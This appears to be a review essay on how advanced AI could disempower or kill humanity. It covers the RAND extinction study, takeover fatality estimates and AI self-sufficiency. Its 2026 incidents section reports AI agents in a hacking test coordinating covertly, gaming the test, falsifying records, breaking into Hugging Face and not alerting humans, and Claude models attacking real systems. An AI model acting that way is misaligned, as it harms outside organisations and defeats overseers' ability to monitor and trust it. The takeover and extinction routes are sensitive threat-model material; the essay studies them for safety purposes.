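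In *Post AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), Kulveit makes the broader criticism that economists take for granted that consumers are human, that people's preferences are fairly stable, and that somebody enforces property rights. A property right is often just an entry in a database that a state is willing to back with force. And far more capable AI systems might be able to change people's preferences, much as parents can usually change what a five-year-old wants.

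In the comments, Kulveit gave the central assumptions of Trammell and Patel's essay about a 1% chance of holding if things continue on their present course, but he didn't show how he got this figure. Another commenter objected that his criticisms don't undermine forecasts of labour's falling share. That seems right, since Restrepo's result doesn't depend on who buys the output. Kulveit's criticisms matter much more for predictions that people will keep what they own.

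### A weakened society and a final shock

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the economy and the state can work smoothly long after people have lost control of them. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different gradual route, in which many smaller harms weaken society until something triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh calls such risks "accumulative" and contrasts them with "decisive" ones, in which a very powerful AI causes one sudden disaster.

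Her explanation uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated system affect one another. A small failure spreads through the connections between parts, setting off other failures and feeding back on itself. Past some threshold, one more small disturbance changes the whole system. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each do little harm but together change the climate.

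Her story takes place in 2040. Propaganda tailored to each listener has made public debate almost impossible. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new ones have appeared. Each problem makes the others harder to manage. For example, people who can't tell real evidence from fakes struggle to agree on what to do about unemployment.

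The sudden failure Christiano describes also begins with a shock to a fragile society, but some of his AI systems use the shock to gain power. Kasirzadeh's account doesn't require AI systems that seek power, which makes it easier to connect with present harms such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. But evidence of those harms doesn't show that they will add up to an unrecoverable collapse. She leaves it to other work to determine where the critical thresholds lie. Without knowing those thresholds, nobody can say how close a society is to collapse, or whether repairs are keeping pace with the damage.

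### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both gradual accounts underestimate people because they include only feedback that makes things worse. In these accounts, people lose their jobs, privacy and influence but hardly fight back. In the past, however, disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s.

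Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes and cultural opposition to AI as things people ought to try, but say much less about what people are likely to do. Jedlička's criticism of their forecast is therefore fair, though a little harsh on the paper as a whole. His historical examples are mixed evidence. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, and the machines spread anyway.

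Skilled professionals may organise better than the Luddites did. American screenwriters, for instance, went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. In the comments on Trammell and Patel's essay, one of Kulveit's co-authors wrote that the window for effective revolt is "closing, not opening", because AI could help police spot dissent early and armies would need fewer people.

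Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect, as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. Warnings about AI could have the opposite effect and prevent what they predict, by getting people to act in time. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations become strong enough to redirect AI development, which could happen well before AI surpasses humans.

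The reaction might also split society. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or closest relationships depend on AI, in conflict with radicals who have lost their work or their independence to it. He also expects different regions to take different paths. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. For humans to lose influence worldwide, it would have to happen despite these differences. Kulveit and colleagues fear that it could, because if cautious countries gave up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies might belong to the states whose people had the least say.

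Jedlička doesn't work out how strong a backlash would have to be to change the outcome, and he accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Events might match the gradual accounts for years before a sudden revolt. A failed revolt, he adds, could strengthen the people already in power and delay change for decades.

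## Whether AI could kill everyone: the RAND study and its critics

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. They asked whether an AI could kill every human being if it tried, but not whether one would try. They counted only the death of the whole species, so a disaster that left a few thousand healthy survivors would not qualify.

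Vermeer's Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes the RAND team's method. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. They gave no probabilities, because they doubted that such forecasts help governments reduce the risk.

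One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but failing to find one among three dangers wouldn't prove it, because an AI might use a fourth method or several at once.

### Warheads, diseases and greenhouse gases

Vermeer and colleagues considered three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. A government might give an AI a role in launch decisions. An AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, with propaganda or false technical data, or it might gain control of the weapons without permission. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that there is "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

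The nine nuclear powers have a little over 12,000 warheads. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Burning cities would fill the sky with ash, though with less of it than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. That impact killed nearly every large land animal, and a milder winter could still starve humanity, because we depend on farming.

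A commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* was less optimistic in October 2026. Williams (2026), in *Humanity could become extinct by 2100*, reports that the commission identified 17 global threats to health, two of which could cause extinction this century in the most extreme scenarios. These are a nuclear war that leads to worldwide famine and the use of AI to develop biological weapons. The commission considers both unlikely. *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) specifies that the AI threat is malicious use, which begins with people's goals rather than an AI's.

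RAND's team also took disease seriously. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce humanity to 4,000, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million. The team thought engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone they infected, but would be much less likely to reach communities that had isolated themselves, so an AI would have to find and kill those people some other way. The team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out.

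The clearest physical threat the RAND team found was extreme global warming caused by industrial gases. Some of these gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles, but a few hundred million tonnes of these gases could leave nowhere on Earth fit to live. That is less than the mass of plastic that people make each year. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

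The RAND researchers also wrote that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in releasing the gas. A hostile government could presumably attempt the same thing, so the finding shows that extinction is physically possible but not that AI makes it much more likely. Anyone attempting the release would also find it very hard to hide. In 2018, atmospheric scientists noticed that somebody was releasing roughly 13,000 extra tonnes a year of a banned gas, and later traced much of it to eastern China. The amount in RAND's scenario is more than ten thousand times larger.

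The team acknowledged that if methods were combined, each would have to do less. They added that a small group of survivors might be large enough to continue the species and still die in the next natural disaster. Extinction is therefore more likely than the three separate verdicts suggest, but it would also be slower, giving survivors some chance to recover.

### Four things the AI would need

From the three routes, Vermeer and colleagues drew up a list of what an AI would need to cause extinction:

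1. the objective of causing it
2. access to the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. a way to keep itself running once nobody is left to maintain it
4. enough skill at persuasion and deception to get people's help and stop them noticing in time

They concluded that an AI without all four would fail. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that has them, perhaps unintentionally.

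The third requirement reflects the problem that keeps Sable from killing everyone early on. A pandemic would cut off the AI's power and computers long before the disease reached the last isolated village. The requirement fits the climate route less well, because a gas that lasts for centuries would go on warming the planet even if the AI that released it no longer existed. The Sociable's list of minimum capabilities for that route doesn't include surviving without people.

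The second requirement could become easier to meet as robots spread. In a separate paper, RAND warns that millions of robots might be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". RAND also says that existing security practices could reduce the danger if properly applied.

### An AI with no wish to kill anyone

The first requirement conflicts with the argument from resources, in which an AI could kill everyone through indifference alone. Vermeer and colleagues say that none of their scenarios could happen by accident.

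They have good reasons for saying so about those scenarios. An indifferent AI would have no reason to hunt for survivors on remote islands or fill the air with a gas it had no use for. But if an AI covered the Earth with factories, their waste heat could warm the whole planet, including the islands. The three routes don't include waste heat, which could kill people without the AI planning to kill them or searching for those in hiding.

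RAND's physical findings don't depend on the AI's goals. If an AI started a nuclear war only to weaken its opponents, there would be as many warheads and places to hide as if it were trying to kill everyone. It would also still need machines, mines and power stations to act on a large scale.

The ability to survive without people matters more if the AI causes extinction while pursuing another goal. An AI that valued extinction for its own sake might accept being destroyed along with the last humans, but an AI that wanted paperclips would lose everything it cared about. Such an AI needs to deceive people only while they can still intervene. In Critch's production web scenario, people eventually understand what the companies are doing but can't stop them.

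The claim that extinction has to be deliberate is therefore weakened more than the study's other findings. It is convincing if people still inspect factories, track emissions and can act on what they find, but much less so if AI systems already run the world.

### Winning control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, made this its main criticism in June 2025. It argued that those who seize power seldom do it by killing all their new subjects. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The Observatory argued that once an AI had won control, it could cause human extinction by any means and over any length of time.

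It also objected that RAND had tried to guess the plans of something far more intelligent than its researchers, and had given no reason why an AI would limit itself to three methods. An AI might manipulate people's beliefs until they don't resist, or steal money and hire people to do what it can't do itself.

The Dutch example supports part of this. Far less than 1% of the population had died when the country surrendered, even counting everyone who died in the five days of fighting. Control of the country then made mass murder easier. The occupiers killed around three-quarters of the country's Jews, more than 100,000 people, using lists and transport that Dutch officials and railways helped provide.

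But the bombing did not defeat the Netherlands by itself. Germany had already invaded with a much larger army, and the Dutch surrendered because they could see they would lose. An AI would need some equivalent of that army. The occupation also ended after five years, because Germany's enemies abroad were still fighting. An AI that controlled the whole world would have no such enemies, which makes permanent control easier to imagine but does not explain how the AI would gain that control.

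One reader accused the Observatory of moving the goalposts, arguing that losing control wouldn't make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. That's true, but several of the obstacles RAND identified depend on human resistance. An AI in charge of governments wouldn't need to hide a chemical plant from inspectors, and isolated communities would struggle to hide from it for centuries.

So the reply shows that humanity would not be safe just because an AI failed to kill everyone in a single campaign, but it doesn't refute RAND's findings about such a campaign. The reply also depends on explaining how an AI would win control, which the Observatory does only briefly. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues in more detail that AI systems no smarter than humans could come to outnumber them and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they acted together.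 In *AI 2027*, governments provide the AI with an army.

The order of events also affects which defences are worth having. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, because people care about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. Most of these would help against an AI that attacked while it was still weak, but one that had already taken over could ignore a treaty on greenhouse gases or switch off the disease monitoring.

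### The people an AI would still need

An AI in control would still have reason to keep people alive while it depended on them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a milestone for the end of that dependence in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. A population of AI systems would reach it by becoming self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. Its robots would have to maintain the power grid, mine quartz, make chips from it and replace one another as they wore out.

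Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they disagree mainly about robots. Lee doubts that machines will soon match the human hand or run for years without expensive repairs. He mentions a company whose delivery robots worked well on a university campus six years ago. The company has grown since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, and that AI is improving the software quickly.

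Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and more than 100 million after fourteen. The number still working would also depend on how long each robot lasts. If each lasted only a few weeks, nearly all of the ten-year total would be scrap.

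Lee's other doubt is about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on such work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks a superintelligence might do without robots by inventing tiny machines that reproduce themselves.

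Lee and Cotra agree that an AI could run a society well before it was self-sufficient. People would wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI told them, like the workers in *AI 2027*'s special economic zones. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra suggested that such an AI might need only thousands of people, while Lee thought it might need tens of millions.

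During that period, an AI could have control but still depend on human workers, so human extinction would harm it too. Workers would have some power to refuse, and they would have more if Lee's numbers are right than if Cotra's are. The Observatory's slow path to extinction could begin only once the AI no longer needed those workers.

### How many people would die

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to estimate the death toll of a successful AI takeover. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he put the chance of human extinction at about 25% and expected about half of all living people to die. Both figures apply only if misaligned AI systems have already seized effectively all power, so they don't measure how likely that is. Greenblatt described the piece as "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

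He counts an outcome as extinction only if the takeover causes everyone to die within 300 years. His definition of death includes some things most people would consider just as bad, such as an AI rewriting someone's personality without consent. He considers three causes separately.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider harm |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
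| AI systems want to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industry has not already caused extinction | 25% of people die on average |

If the three causes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to extinction is

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22,

which Greenblatt rounds up to 25%. He estimates that about 35% of people die on average when humanity survives, so the expected share of deaths is

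0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

The average of one half combines some outcomes in which everyone dies with others in which most people live, so it doesn't mean that he expects half of humanity to die in a typical takeover.

His figure for industrial expansion assumes that an AI would give up little by sparing people. He agrees that AI systems with all the power and no reason to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of growth, but he gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight reason. He first estimates a 20% chance that a slight reason would not be enough, for instance because the AI was very impatient, or because rival AIs were racing to expand and couldn't agree to slow down. That leaves a 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% chance that people are safe from industrial growth. He raises this to about 75% because some AI systems might care about humans a good deal, or not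 want to expand quickly.

The slight reason could be concern for humans, or the hope of a reward from someone else who cares about them, such as aliens the AI might one day meet. Greenblatt includes acausal trade in the second category. In acausal trade, two parties who can never communicate each help the other because they predict that the other will do the same. When a commenter asked how much of his optimism came from each source, he guessed 60% from trade and 40% from the AI's own concern.

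This is a lot of weight to put on trading partners whom nobody has ever observed. One commenter put the chance of even slight caring, from all these sources, at no more than 10–15%. With 15% in place of Greenblatt's 85%, and a slight reason still being enough 85% of the time, people would have only a

0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 13%

chance of being safe from industrial growth, apart from cases in which the AI doesn't want to grow quickly. Most of the disagreement about extinction after a takeover therefore comes down to a single number that nobody knows how to measure.

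Another critic, in the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, argued that an AI that cares slightly about people won't necessarily devote a small share of its resources to them. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. An AI could similarly prefer a world with humans to the same world without them, and still use every star for something it liked better. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI sets aside a tiny share of whatever it has. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

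People often behave that way, but it is uncertain whether training would give AI systems the same habit. Greenblatt became less optimistic during the discussion. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. If the 25% covers only industrial expansion, as his earlier 15% did, the total chance of extinction rises to about 32%.

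The critics also thought Greenblatt had underestimated deaths during the takeover. He observed that human coups are surprisingly bloodless and thought some of the reasons would apply to AI. Several commenters replied that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI might see only potential enemies. Greenblatt accepted, as Christiano had, that a less powerful AI would be more likely to kill on a large scale. But he pointed out that the AI in *AI 2027* gains almost nothing from killing people at the end, and that an earlier attack would have risked a strong human response while the AI was still building up power.

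One commenter suggested that an AI might start a nuclear war to remove obstacles, provided that enough robots survived to rebuild. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity. RAND also expected survivors, but the *Lancet* commission's worst case has a far higher death toll than Greenblatt's guess.

### Everyone, or hardly anyone

*John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2026 that a middle outcome, in which AI kills much of humanity but not everyone, is unlikely. Levin reasons that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight desperately, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. Armies, hospitals and power grids can hold deaths down for a while, but once they fail, deaths rise very quickly. He compares this to fatal airliner crashes, about half of which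 kill everyone on board, while few kill around half the people on board.

Humans live on every continent, unlike the passengers on an airliner, who are all in one place when it crashes. RAND's team found humans hard to wipe out because they are so spread out. Past disasters have often killed many people but not everyone. The Black Death, for example, killed between a third and a half of Europe's population. Levin's argument works better for an AI that deliberately keeps killing until no one is left than for one that causes a single disaster and stops.

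Levin also questions whether a rogue AI would weigh its actions carefully. When current systems defy people, he writes, they have usually slipped into a delusional or malicious persona. A future system might likewise decide to kill everyone even if it would lose a great deal by doing so. Such an AI would meet RAND's first requirement, having the objective of extinction, without anyone having intended it. But an AI that wasn't thinking clearly would probably be worse at meeting the other three requirements.

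He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures cover all outcomes, including those in which no AI takes over. For takeovers alone, he expects about 89% of people to die. The numbers match if every takeover kills at least 1% of humanity and the middle group loses half its people on average:

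(29 + 8 × 0.5) / 37 ≈ 0.89.

That leaves out the kind of takeover the Observatory had in mind, in which people give up after a very small share of them have died. If 10 percentage points of Levin's 63% went to takeovers of that kind instead, the expected death toll of a takeover would fall from 89% to about 70%, but the chance of extinction would not change.

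## What the 2026 incidents and tests show about the early steps

In 2026, AI agents (systems that work through long tasks on their own) took several of the early steps on the proposed paths to catastrophe without permission. In the best-documented case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody has observed the later steps of any path, such as AI systems running an economy for their own ends.

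In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned from six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning and actions. OpenAI also published its own technical report.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to measure its models' capabilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents without the usual safeguards and tried to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. On 8 July some of them found a way to leave messages in software they all shared. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way over the next five days. Agents also reached the internet, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

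About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories and some private data. They went from having access to one machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

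The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut it down. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alarm about agents breaking into its internal systems.

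### What the agents appeared to want

The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the hacking.

However, the agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They spent days trying to make the cheat look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and that the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers.

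OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for ready-made solutions. The two motives often went together. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' work, and 66 in getting shared infrastructure or login details more generally. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

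The agents' behaviour is close to what Omohundro predicted of his chess robot. But it doesn't settle the dispute about whether capable systems seek resources by default, because OpenAI's training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one earlier exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program but copied it instead and received a reward. OpenAI found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more often as training went on.

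The agents may therefore have been repeating a learned habit instead of working out for themselves that resources are useful. Although the effect on Hugging Face is the same either way, the cause matters for prevention. Developers can try to stop rewarding a habit, but removing those rewards might not be enough if seeking resources follows from almost any goal.

### Hundreds of agents, and nobody told a human

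During the busiest period of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board took part. They divided up the work, took orders from coordinators and eventually signed some messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, but such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

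Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried. This suggests that agents won't reliably come forward unprompted, at least when nearly all of them are copies of one model. In the debate over *AI 2027*, Davidson suggested that an AI might reveal a plot in return for a reward. The incident doesn't test that idea, because nobody had offered a reward and some agents saw no easy way to contact anyone.

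Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their tasks, or that ended their runs, so that the others could learn about the scorer. Several thought they had already lost their chance of a good score, so they were giving up little. Like single copies of Agent-4, these agents accepted being switched off, but Wijk and colleagues do not report any collective effort by the agents to avoid shutdown.

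### Where the resemblance to a takeover ends

Like Sable's copies in their first steps, these agents found one another and took access nobody had granted them. But the investigators found no plan that went beyond the test. One early organiser handed its notes to an agent that could run longer, so the project outlasted some of its members, but its purpose stayed the same.

The agents' deception was also mostly narrow. They tried to fool the scorer they imagined and to get past automatic security checks, and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained records that agents had falsified, all in small and obvious tests, but subtler falsification would have been harder to find. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had joined the attack. The investigators did not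 catch it lying but could not rule out that it had.

Sable and Agent-5 keep what they gain, but the Hugging Face agents made little effort to keep their access. When their stolen login details stopped working, some waited for the service to come back, and one told the others that this route no longer worked.

Access sometimes outlasted the agents that first obtained it. Agents took control of the shared software in late June, and OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy on 6 July. Two days later, new agents had built another message board. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material left over from the earlier break-ins and used it to regain administrator access. This kind of persistence depended on OpenAI continuing to start new agents. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators describe any agent that kept itself running after OpenAI shut it down.

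### Warnings before and after

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some signals could have led it to act sooner. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the shared software. Hacking tests resumed two days later. The leaders in charge of responding to incidents had not understood the significance of the message board.

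The July attack makes it more believable that an AI's cyberattacks could be mistaken for the work of human hackers, as in the extinction stories. Kraus doubted that intelligence agencies would make this mistake, but even OpenAI, which was running the agents, took a week to connect them with the attack. Still, a week is much shorter than the years that Sable stays hidden, and OpenAI recognised the connection once it investigated.

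OpenAI then disabled ExploitGym, and by 25 July it had stopped training and running the research model and others derived from it. It argues that the incident came from an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages between agents. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same kind of test. But a company that ran 100 times as many agents could still have about as many break-ins.

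Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she personally considered the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Bentham's Bulldog had put a 60% chance on people shutting AI down after a near miss. This incident is a weak test of that prediction because it killed nobody, but it did not stop OpenAI from developing more capable models. In September the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software or services that the real target relies on.

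### Similar behaviour at Anthropic

Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Claude models have attacked real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, so they may have believed that their targets were part of the exercise. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

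In a test of Claude Mythos 5, AISI deliberately gave the model internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault fits the argument from indifference better than it fits stories about hostile machines. It also means a system can harm outsiders without a long-term plan, although such harm may end with the task.

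### A harder network

The July attack showed what agents might do without permission, while AISI's test in December 2026 measured what newer models could do when told to attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Until April, no model had completed an AISI simulation of an attack on even a small, weakly defended network.

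Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are too many to be a fluke, but the model could still fail sometimes. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs (0.78<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.05).

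The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Hugging Face's defenders, by contrast, removed the agents about two days after the agents first ran commands on its machines. The December result is therefore strong evidence that the models can get through a fairly secure network on their own, but much weaker evidence that they could stay there once people started looking for them. It doesn't show whether they would attack a network without being asked to.

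### Safe because they are limited

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that a higher risk would have been discovered.

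Their review was fairly light. They based it only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access to private data for a separate review in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

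Any reassurance based on a model's limited abilities has to be reassessed for each more capable model. The December test covered OpenAI's models, so it does not overturn METR's judgement about Anthropic's, but it shows how quickly one of the relevant abilities can improve.

AI agents still face other limits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied the risk of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents operate inside a company without its knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot. According to a summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very robust.

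None of the incidents showed an AI system pursuing a goal for months, defending computers against a determined effort to take them back, or surviving without human maintainers, which is one of RAND's four requirements for extinction. The Hugging Face agents ran on chips that OpenAI owned and people maintained, and neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators describe a copy of the research model running anywhere else.

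## How precise the accounts are, and what precision is worth

The incidents of 2026 can test only the early steps of a path. To judge the later steps, researchers have asked specialists which published accounts they find likely and examined the evidence for them. Researchers sent out one of the first of these surveys in 2020, when most alternatives to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's original scenarios existed only as blog posts.

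### A survey and two reviews

In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100% among five scenarios and an "other" category. Three scenarios involved misaligned AI taking control: a takeover by a superintelligence and the two failures that Christiano had described in 2019. The remaining two were war and misuse.

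The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, but individual researchers' answers were much more lopsided. About 77% of them gave at least one scenario 5% or less, and at least one researcher gave each scenario 70% or more. On average, answers for a given scenario lay 9 to 18 percentage points from the centre. If the researchers had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option, the figure would have been about 28 points. Their confidence was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

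The "other" category had the highest median, at 20%. Most of the scenarios respondents described under it had no public write-up, which means these specialists put more weight on a mixture of largely unpublished paths than on any single well-known one.

The survey's scenarios overlapped, and its definition of an AI catastrophe technically included a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented. Clarke and colleagues agreed in the comments that they should have made this clearer. The respondents had chosen to work on AI risk, and they answered years before *AI 2027* or *Gradual Disempowerment* came out.

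Two years later, part of Google DeepMind's safety team reviewed existing threat models, meaning accounts of how a danger arises and does harm. Kenton and colleagues published the details in *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022). A summary by the DeepMind team sorts the models by the technical cause of the misalignment and by how it leads to catastrophe. The team then looked for a model that all its members found plausible. In the one they settled on, developers scale up existing methods, and the resulting system seeks power for goals nobody intended. People fail to notice in time because the system deceives them.

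This was a consensus among some members of one team, and colleagues who read the same work can share the same mistakes. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, a guide to the same models, calls the classification inadequate because it misses differences between the technical causes described in those models.

Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examines evidence rather than plausibility. It divides the argument into separate claims, such as that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals and that some of these will seek power, and looks for support for each. At the time there were no public examples of AI systems seeking power because of misaligned goals, so the claim about power-seeking relied on theory. Hadshar concluded that it was "hard to be extremely confident" either that such power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.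 Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still quote that conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

The break-in at Hugging Face is now a partial example, although the agents seem to have done it only to pass a test. The claim that power-seeking would permanently disempower humanity is still untested, as it was in 2023.

### Flowcharts from hazard to harm

Hadshar's claims are broad, and humanity could lose power permanently in many ways. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) tries to specify the stages leading to catastrophe for six dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and conflict between countries. For each, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of one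 example and marks where people could intervene.

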